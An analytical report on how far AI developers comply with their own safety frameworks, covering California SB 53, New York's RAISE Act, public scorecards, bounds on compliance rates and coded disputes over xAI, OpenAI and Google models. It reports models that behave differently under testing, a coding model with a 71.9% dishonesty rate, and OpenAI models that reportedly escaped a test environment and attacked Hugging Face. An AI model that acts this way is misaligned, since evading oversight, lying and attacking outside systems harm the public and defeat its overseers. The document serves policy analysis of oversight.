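# Estimating compliance with AI safety commitments when developers decide which models are covered

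## Safety frameworks and who decides which models they cover

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the developer will put in place once a model has them. Most leading developers publish one, and California law now requires large developers to follow their own. The developer usually also decides whether the framework covers a given model, which makes compliance hard to measure from outside. If a developer never tests a model, or tests it and wrongly clears it, its publications may show no sign of a problem. The number of known violations can therefore be well below the actual number.

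### How a framework works

The idea of safety frameworks dates from 2023, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The policy it described specifies the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which the developer should stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR offered this as a first step and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

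METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces a typical rule from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using 2021 tools. OpenAI must then have appropriate security controls while developing the model, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying it. Such a level is a capability threshold, the point at which a dangerous ability requires stronger safeguards. The rule has a clear if-then form, but it doesn't quantify "meaningful" or "sufficiently."

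Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments to publish and follow such policies, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, but only nine contained capability thresholds, the central element of these frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it legally required.

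### What the law now requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025 and now in force, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the copy of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, these large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. These are broadly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When large developers release a new or "substantially modified" model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use.

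SB 53 sets no capability threshold and prescribes no safeguards. The framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it determines that a modification is substantial. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The developer's obligations therefore depend on a document that it writes and can revise, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can also choose which document counts as its framework. Gallagher, who writes from the viewpoint of a campaign group that tracks violations, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

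The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that reasonably but wrongly announces that a model is safe does not breach that ban.

The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, describing a system that trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government to verify what they claim. The text of the statute supports ARI on this point, since it provides for reports, whistleblower protection and lawsuits but not routine inspection. An earlier draft included outside audits from 2030, according to a California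 State Assembly committee analysis, but the legislature dropped them. Later amendments, described in a second Assembly analysis, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewrite on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The rewrite (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) repeats California's framework duties almost word for word, including the developer's freedom to define thresholds and substantial modifications. Some of its procedures are stricter. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days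 in California. They also need the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas California lets them set any reasonable schedule.

The larger difference may be who administers the New York law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the state's Department of Financial Services receives broad power to make rules, which the responsible agency in California lacks. The department could conceivably use this power to limit what developers now decide for themselves. Penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The earlier figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to another law firm's note, MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

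Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All these state laws face some risk because a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules that they consider too burdensome.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can meet them. Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define their own tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, but the developer still decides where to set them. The Act itself, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,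 from August 2026. For a large company, that maximum is far higher than the fines either American state can impose.

### The judgements that put a model in scope

Whether a safeguard is applied to a model depends on several scope decisions, which are judgements on whether a framework duty applies to a given model, update or internal use. The developer makes nearly all of them. If an early decision is that a duty does not apply, the later decisions are usually never made.

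The first question is whether an update counts as a new model. Developers update their products often, and if an update counts as the old model, the old assessment can apply to it. Google reasoned this way in February 2026, when a spokesperson told Gallagher's group that existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered an upgraded "Deep Think" mode.

Even when a developer acknowledges that it has updated a model, its framework may not require a new assessment. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but Google decides what is material. This judgement is probably the hardest for outsiders to check, because a developer that decides against testing produces no result to dispute.

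If a developer does test a model, it tests for the dangers on its own list, and these lists differ. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that is good at manipulating people could therefore trigger obligations for Google DeepMind but not for Meta. Developers can also change their lists. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its framework in February 2026. A developer can also exempt a single model because of its purpose, as xAI did when it said that its limit on dishonest answers did not apply to a coding model.

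An honest developer can mistakenly find that a model falls below the threshold, because the result depends on how hard the testers work to bring out the model's abilities. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address this effort. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

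Sometimes the evidence does not settle the matter. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, where Holden Karnofsky led the work on the current framework. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In such cases, the decision depends on whether low risk or high risk has to be shown, and the developer usually decides that too.

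SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's own staff use needs no public transparency report. The developer's safety framework must still address risks from internal use, but the developer chooses how. For example, Anthropic's new Risk Reports include internal models when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

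After a developer accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, it still has to determine which safeguards apply. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, but argued that the associated safeguards against misalignment applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods.

Small errors add up across a chain of judgements. If each of the six wrongly ended the process in 5% of the cases that reached it, about 26% of the cases that should have led to a safeguard (1 − 0.95⁶) would end without one. The 5% is illustrative; nobody has measured the real figure.

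Legislators exclude some cases before developers make any judgement. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. California's lawmakers anticipated part of the difficulty and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. However, that instruction applies only to which companies and models the statute covers and does not address the judgements developers make within their frameworks.

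### Should the developer decide?

The main argument for letting developers decide which models are covered is that they know their models best. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and that governments that act too early risk entrenching ineffective policies. AEI likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

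Karnofsky adds a practical objection to rigid rules, including those a company imposes on itself. A commitment that made sense at first can later tie staff to work that does little for safety, and people who find a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. But Karnofsky also believes that Anthropic's framework led it to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) than it otherwise would have. This is one insider's judgement about one company, but it counts against the view that such frameworks are only for show.

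The argument against letting developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold is that they benefit from deciding it hasn't. A developer that declares a threshold crossed takes on costs and perhaps delays, while its competitors carry on. Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's previous framework, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own, with great damage to the business and, in Karnofsky's view, little benefit to the public. This created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

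Karnofsky's description of the pressure deserves more weight than his statement that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls. He worked on these decisions full-time, and companies seldom volunteer such information. The description did support his case for a revision that removed the commitment to pause, but Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, also accept that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. His statement about Anthropic's calls may well be true, but he took part in the decisions, outsiders cannot examine them, and the statement covers only one company.

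The proposed remedies differ. Karnofsky would encourage candour by attaching milder consequences to an admission of risk. Gallagher points instead to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Williams and Freund support much of Anthropic's revision but conclude that the company will be "grading its own homework" for now.

Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them design the tests and supply the evidence. It is a much weaker reason to let them make the final decision on the result, since outside auditors could review the same evidence. But an incentive to misjudge does not prove that any developer has misjudged, and the known disputes are only the cases that somebody happened to notice. How much harm developer discretion does in practice depends on how many duties developers have missed, including unreported ones,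 and nobody has yet produced that number.

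## What counts of public disclosures can and cannot show

Several groups have scored AI companies against their safety promises. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford calculated the score that looks most like a compliance rate, an average of 53% across sixteen companies. It measures how often they found evidence in a company's own publications that the company had kept a promise. The true compliance rate could be far higher, or lower if some published statements are wrong.

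### How the researchers arrived at 53%

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that fifteen companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments are broader than safety frameworks. Companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, mark AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on what their models can do. They also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model.

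The White House text doesn't specify what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and wrote criteria for awarding a point. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of the researchers scored every case independently, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

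A zero means that the search didn't find sufficient evidence of compliance, not that the company broke the commitment. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which staff attack a system to find its faults. It still scored zero for them because it had not shown that they covered the required kinds of risk. Google scored zero for securing model weights because it had published nothing about how it secured them when training its Gemini models. The lack of disclosure is weak evidence that Google left the weights unprotected.

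The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average depends somewhat on the method. Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the conference version, and weighting the eight commitments equally lowers it to 49%.

Some points don't reflect a disclosure, because the researchers usually awarded the point by default when an indicator didn't apply to a company. For example, eight companies whose main models produce no audio or images got full marks for watermarking. Default points account for 36 of the 256, and without them the average is 220 out of 444, or about 50%. They also explain why the paper's figure for model weight security is 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. The difference matches three default points that Palantir received because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier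 models.

The two scorers agreed on 76% of the cases before discussion. This is only moderate agreement, because two people who each gave points to a random half of the cases would agree about 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and uncertainty about how they apply to each company.

It is also uncertain which models the commitments cover. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by scoring one flagship model per company. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that may well not have met the July description. Outside scorers, like developers, have to decide which models are covered, and if they score a model that the commitments did not cover,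 a zero is not a violation.

### Disclosure, promise and adherence

A company can publish a lot about its safety work, make demanding promises, or keep its promises without doing the other two. Disclosure, the quality of the promises and adherence to them therefore need separate measures.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the quality of companies' safety commitments. They graded twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came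 third. Anthropic has since replaced the version that was graded.

These grades concern only what the frameworks commit companies to do, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". A company with a poor grade could still keep all its promises, because vague promises are easy to keep. A developer that promises only to consider a pause complies by considering one. A company can also break a specific promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They accept that their method may underrate companies that have good practices but publish little detail, and overrate companies that publish detailed documents but don't follow them well. They add that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

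For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F. The indicators include the contents of safety frameworks, the behaviour of models on standard tests, harmful incidents, and whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, so a grade can't be converted into a share of promises kept.

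Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add safety controls. The Future of Life Institute itself concedes two limitations that matter more for estimating compliance. It has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

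Public evidence can directly measure adherence to a promise to publish something, because a missing document is itself a violation. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, run by the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025), checked whether the sixteen original signatories of the AI Seoul Summit commitments had produced the promised policies on severe risks. It found that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Stelling and colleagues later named six companies that had committed to publishing a framework but still had not done so. Two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. But when a company has published a framework, the tracker can't show whether the company follows it.

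| Scorecard | Evidence | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own publications | Average of 53% | Disclosure |
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of safety frameworks | Median of 18% | Quality of the promise |
| Future of Life Institute | Publications, news reports, model tests and a survey | C+ to F | A mixture of disclosure, promises and conduct |
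| The Midas Project | Published policies | Most of 16 companies fell short | Adherence to a promise to publish |

### The compliance rates that 53% allows

Nobody knows what happened in the cases where Wang and colleagues found no evidence, but an analyst can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest compliance rates that fit the data. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, in work that includes the book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). The analyst starts with as few assumptions as possible, calculates the bounds, and then shows how much each further assumption narrows them.

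The calculation needs two unknown quantities. Let *f* be the share of awarded points for which the company had not in fact kept the commitment, and *s* the share of zeros for which it had. Then:

compliance rate = 0.53 × (1 − *f*) + 0.47 × *s*

The scorecard gives the share of scores with a point (0.53) and the share without one (0.47), but it does not give *f* or *s*.

If every point is deserved, *f* is zero. If a zero score also gives no information about what the company did, *s* can be anything from 0 to 1. The compliance rate then ranges from 53%, if no company complied in the cases without evidence, to 100%, if all of them did. If the disclosures could also be false, the worst case is that *f* is 1 and *s* is 0. The lower bound then falls to zero, so the data are consistent with any compliance rate.

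Even with truthful disclosures, the range is 47 percentage points wide, equal to the share of scores without a point. Scoring another hundred companies would leave the range just as wide if they disclosed as little as the first sixteen, whereas interviewing more people shrinks the margin of error in an opinion poll.

The range is even wider for model weight security. Leaving out Palantir's default points, companies earned 8 of 45 points, so compliance could be between 18% and 100%. Companies also have the best reason to keep quiet about this commitment, because a detailed description of their defences could help an attacker.

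The lower bound of 53% holds only if companies were honest and what they disclosed amounts to keeping the commitment. Wang and colleagues awarded points for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against them. Meta received its point for protecting children because of partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers observed that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A reader could believe everything Meta published about those partnerships and still think it had not kept the commitment.

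The scorecard records evidence only of promises kept, and companies rarely disclose that they have broken one. This rules out a common way of handling missing data, in which pollsters assume that people who didn't answer resemble those who did, at least after some adjustment. If every disclosure is true, the same assumption would put compliance at 100%.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

A zero on the public reporting commitment is more informative than other zeros because this commitment requires companies to publish, so a missing report is a violation rather than a gap in the evidence. Companies earned 72 of the 112 points for this commitment. Counting the 40 zeros as violations lowers the upper bound on compliance across all commitments from 100% to 92%.

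This step depends on the researchers having found all the relevant documents and read the commitment correctly. Some of the 40 cases are debatable. Microsoft published safety evaluations of Phi-4 but scored zero for reporting them because they didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The White House text asked companies to report tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly.

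The lower bound depends on how many of the points are undeserved. An auditor could estimate this by checking a random sample of the 256 points against internal records. If the auditor established that at most 10% of all 256 were undeserved, the lower bound would rise from zero to 48%, but the upper bound would not change.

One could also lower the upper bound by assuming that companies comply no more often where they are silent than where they disclose. If exactly 10% of the points were wrong, compliance would be 90% where companies disclosed, and therefore at most 90% overall. The assumption seems reasonable for most commitments but doubtful for security, where a careful company may publish less than a careless one.

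The strongest assumption is that any company that kept a commitment would have published evidence of it. If so, every zero is a violation, and the compliance rate is exactly 53%, provided the disclosures are true. The argument for this assumption is that publishing takes little effort and brings good publicity, so a company that had evidence would publish it.

A company can have a policy that is not fully public, so a count of public disclosures may understate compliance. Wang and colleagues mention that a company may withhold information because of security concerns, or because it has no authority to reveal what it has shared with governments or other companies. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, while Meta and Google DeepMind provided details through its survey or had published related material.

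Companies that disclose more can also draw criticism for what they disclose. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external safety tests related to its internal use of a model, and its disclosure showed that the tests ended only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use, but did not make that recommendation to any of OpenAI's competitors.

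The most direct way to narrow the range is to audit a random sample of the zeros. An auditor could use internal records to find out how often the company had complied without disclosing it. If the audit showed that companies had complied in at most a quarter of the 184 zeros outside public reporting, and if the disclosures were true, the overall rate would lie between 53% and 63%. Researchers can instead try to infer something about cases without disclosures from leaks and complaints, but they then need assumptions about which violations become known.

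| Assumption | Possible compliance rate | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | No justification needed |
| Every point reflects a commitment kept | 53% to 100% | Checking a random sample of disclosures against internal records |
| As above, and every missing public report is a violation | 53% to 92% | A thorough search and a fair reading of the duty to publish |
| As above, and companies complied in at most a quarter of the other zeros | 53% to 63% | A random audit of cases without public evidence |
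| Every point reflects a commitment kept, and companies always publish evidence when they comply | 53% | Evidence that companies have no reason to stay silent |

Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The last row of the table gives the most precise answer but relies on the assumption that is hardest to believe. The one-quarter figure in the row above is only an illustration, because nobody has carried out such an audit.

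### Should companies lose points for staying silent?

Wang and colleagues have a reasonable defence of scoring companies only on what they publish. The companies made their promises in public, many have spoken in favour of transparency, and each controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The method also treats companies more equally than relying on leaks and press coverage, which vary with how much attention a company attracts. Each point for model weight security went to at least one company, which suggests to the researchers that others could disclose more without weakening their defences.

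Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and that they may be keeping their commitments without showing it. Still, someone has to bear the consequences when evidence is missing, and it is fairer for that to be the company, which made the promise and holds the records, than the public.

A scorecard can fairly deny a company credit when public evidence is missing, but its scores don't show how often missing evidence hides a violation. A tax office may refuse a deduction when a taxpayer has no receipt, but not everyone without a receipt invented the expense. The scorecard is fair because companies control their scores, but that control also makes it a poor measure of conduct, since a company could raise its score by publishing documents it has had for years. Comparisons between companies have the same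 problem. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The members may comply more often, or they may only publish more.

The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies publish a report on each one, perhaps six months after signing. These reports would reduce the number of cases without evidence and so narrow the range, but they would still need checking. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for encouraging outsiders to report flaws because it runs a bug bounty, which pays people who find them, but it did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

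Even if the reports on all 480 scores were complete and truthful, they would describe only one flagship model per company. The scorecard would omit most updates, smaller models and internal uses rather than score them as zero.

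## Defining the compliance gap and sorting known disputes by type

An estimate of non-compliance needs a definition that includes undetected violations. Tax authorities already use such a definition when they estimate how much tax people fail to pay, including amounts that officials have not detected. They start from what taxpayers report about themselves, much as outsiders start from what AI developers publish.

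### How tax authorities define what they estimate

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) defines the tax gap as the tax people truly owe for a given year minus the tax they pay on time. The IRS (2024) projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, about 15% of all tax owed, and split it into three parts. Nonfiling, where people don't file a return on time, accounts for $63 billion. Underreporting, where people file on time but understate what they owe, accounts for $539 billion. Underpayment, where people report tax on time but don't pay it on time, accounts for the other $94 billion.

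Each part of the tax gap calls for a different response. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, suggests outreach to people who don't file, clearer rules or targeted audits for underreporting, and collection tools such as instalment agreements for underpayment. The IRS has delayed the update it planned for autumn 2025, so the 2022 projection is still the latest.

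The figures are less certain than they look. The IRS based them largely on audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, statistically corrected for what the auditors missed, and assumed that compliance had not changed since. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the IRS gives no margin of error and has no reliable estimate for companies that never file.

The GAO review also describes two choices that are useful for AI. The tax gap excludes legal tax avoidance, however much revenue it costs, but includes honest mistakes, which the IRS lacks the data to separate from deliberate evasion.

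### From unpaid tax to missed safeguards

The compliance gap can be defined the same way, as the share of scope decisions in which a duty applied and the developer did not meet it, whether or not anyone has noticed. A developer that honestly misjudges a model adds to the gap, but one that writes a lax framework and follows it does not, like a taxpayer who uses a legal loophole.

| Part of the tax gap | Projection for 2022 | Counterpart for AI models |
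|---|---|---|
| Nonfiling | $63 billion | The developer never assessed a model that its framework required it to assess |
| Underreporting | $539 billion | The developer wrongly judged that a model was below a threshold or exempt from it |
| Underpayment | $94 billion | The developer accepted that a model was above a threshold but did not apply the promised safeguards |

The IRS expects to collect $90 billion of the 2022 tax gap eventually, which would leave a net gap of $606 billion. A developer can also comply late. If it promised a safeguard before release but added it two months afterwards, the decision still counts as a violation because the public went without the protection for those two months.

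The analogy with tax is limited, partly because scope decisions have no common unit. The IRS can add a dollar that one person never declared to a dollar that another declared and never paid. But in a count of violations, skipping the tests on a minor update counts the same as releasing, without the promised safeguards, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An analyst could weight violations by seriousness, but there is no agreed scale, and the choice of weights could easily determine the result. A plain count, broken down by type of violation, is cruder but easier to check.

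Tax also has a statute that binds everyone and courts that settle what it means. But each AI developer writes its own framework, so two developers can treat identical models the same way and only one of them break its own rules. Some developers also keep the power to interpret their rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If outsiders had to accept that decision as correct, OpenAI could never wrongly exclude an ambiguous case.

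The compliance gap also differs from the tax gap in what counts as a failure. Someone who owes no tax adds nothing to the tax gap by not filing. The compliance gap includes any required assessment that a developer skips, even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the developer has still missed a duty.

Finally, the percentages aren't comparable. The IRS divides unpaid tax by tax owed. The compliance gap divides violations by all scope decisions, including those in which no duty applied, because nobody knows how many duties applied until someone has examined every decision. A compliance gap of 15% would therefore usually mean that developers fail to meet more than 15% of their duties.

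### A rule for coding each decision

Without a common statute, two analysts could look at the same decision and count it differently. They need a written rule for turning each decision into a data point. The following one has four steps:

1. Find the framework that was in force at the developer on the day of the decision, and judge the developer by that version. This is the own-rule standard. Later versions don't count, and neither do clarifications that the developer first published alongside the model in question.
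2. Copy out the duty in the framework's own words, along with what triggers it and when the developer has to meet it.
3. Establish whether the trigger occurred and what the developer did by the deadline.
4. Code the decision as met, not met or disputed.

"Met" means the developer did everything required by the deadline, or no duty applied. "Not met" means a duty applied on any reasonable reading of the text and the evidence shows the developer didn't fulfill it. "Disputed" means either that the text supports readings with different outcomes or that the evidence doesn't establish what happened.

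For a denial to make a case disputed, the coders must be able to identify words in the framework, or a plausible fact, that would make the denial correct. Otherwise, developers could turn every violation into a dispute by issuing a statement. An accusation needs the same kind of support. Two people should code each decision separately, and if they still disagree after discussing it, the decision is disputed. A final ruling by a court or regulator overrides both coders.

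The coders should also record why a case is disputed, because an auditor with full access to internal records can settle a disagreement about facts but may still not know what an ambiguous sentence requires.

Reports should give any compliance rate twice, once counting the disputed cases as met and once counting them as not met. In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues instead settled on a single score for each case. That makes the result simpler, but readers can't tell how much it depends on close calls.

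The lower figure favours developers with vague frameworks, since vague rules produce disputed cases rather than clear violations. The higher figure has the opposite effect. A developer with a wide range between the two figures could narrow it by writing clearer rules.

Real cases make the rule easier to judge. The Midas Project has publicised four disputes in which the developer has replied and at least some of the company documents are public.

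### Grok Code Fast 1

The clearest case concerns a framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025, which set a numerical limit. The company would accept the risk of deploying a system if the system's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it has a reason to lie, and counts a lie if the two conflict. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

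Six days later xAI issued its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). The new model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post that quotes both documents. In the card, xAI wrote that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in abilities that could be misused, and that the result raised no serious concerns because the model was meant for coding and xAI didn't expect it to be widely used as a general assistant.

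As the post points out, the limit had no exception for weaker models or particular uses. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, which act on their own. xAI's best textual defence may be that the framework's introduction describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize", which sounds optional, though xAI doesn't seem to have made this argument. But the sentence about deployment is specific and unconditional, and a general introduction is weak grounds for ignoring it, so the case is coded "not met".

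xAI reported the score and then exempted the model, like a taxpayer who declares some income and claims an exemption that the law doesn't contain. This puts the case in the underreporting row of the table. California's SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so xAI broke a promise but not that law. xAI has since published a different framework, written to comply with SB 53, but under the own-rule standard this doesn't affect the result.

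The post's author thinks the 50% limit was nearly meaningless, because a model's tendency to lie on request reveals little about whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. That criticism is persuasive, but it concerns the quality of the promise, not whether the developer kept it. By the same rule, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, met the limit because it scored 49%, according to Gallagher, even though that score still reflects frequent dishonesty.

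### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework sets out its rules in a table that lists each capability threshold with its associated risk and safeguards. A model reaches "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. One listed safeguard is protection against misalignment, to a "High" standard, for "large-scale internal deployment". The only condition in that entry is the scale of internal use.

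In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", the document in which its framework requires it to show that safeguards work.

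The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode responded that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

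The framework's wording favours the critics, because the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column that describes the risk but not in the safeguard column. OpenAI's reading still has some support. The safeguards are meant to reduce the associated risk, and the relevant part of that risk arises only if the model is also autonomous. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would be safe.

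But that argument would need good evidence, and OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the card, it said the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

The code is "disputed" because OpenAI can point to words in the framework that make its reading possible, even if that reading is the weaker one. The clarification in the system card doesn't help OpenAI, since the company published it with the model. If OpenAI was required to apply the safeguards, the violation corresponds to underpayment, because the company declared the model High but didn't do everything that classification required.

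The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models reportedly operated on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder asking where the safeguards were now. The attack makes it hard to use the February defence for those later models, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, so the code for the February decision stays the same.

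### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's dispute is more about facts. On 12 February 2026 the company upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder reasoning. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This rise seems clearly large enough to count as the "material increase in performance" that triggers new evaluations, at least on this test. One test of abstract puzzles is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but the clause as Gallagher quotes it refers to performance in general.

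Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Those included Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which dates from the previous November. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

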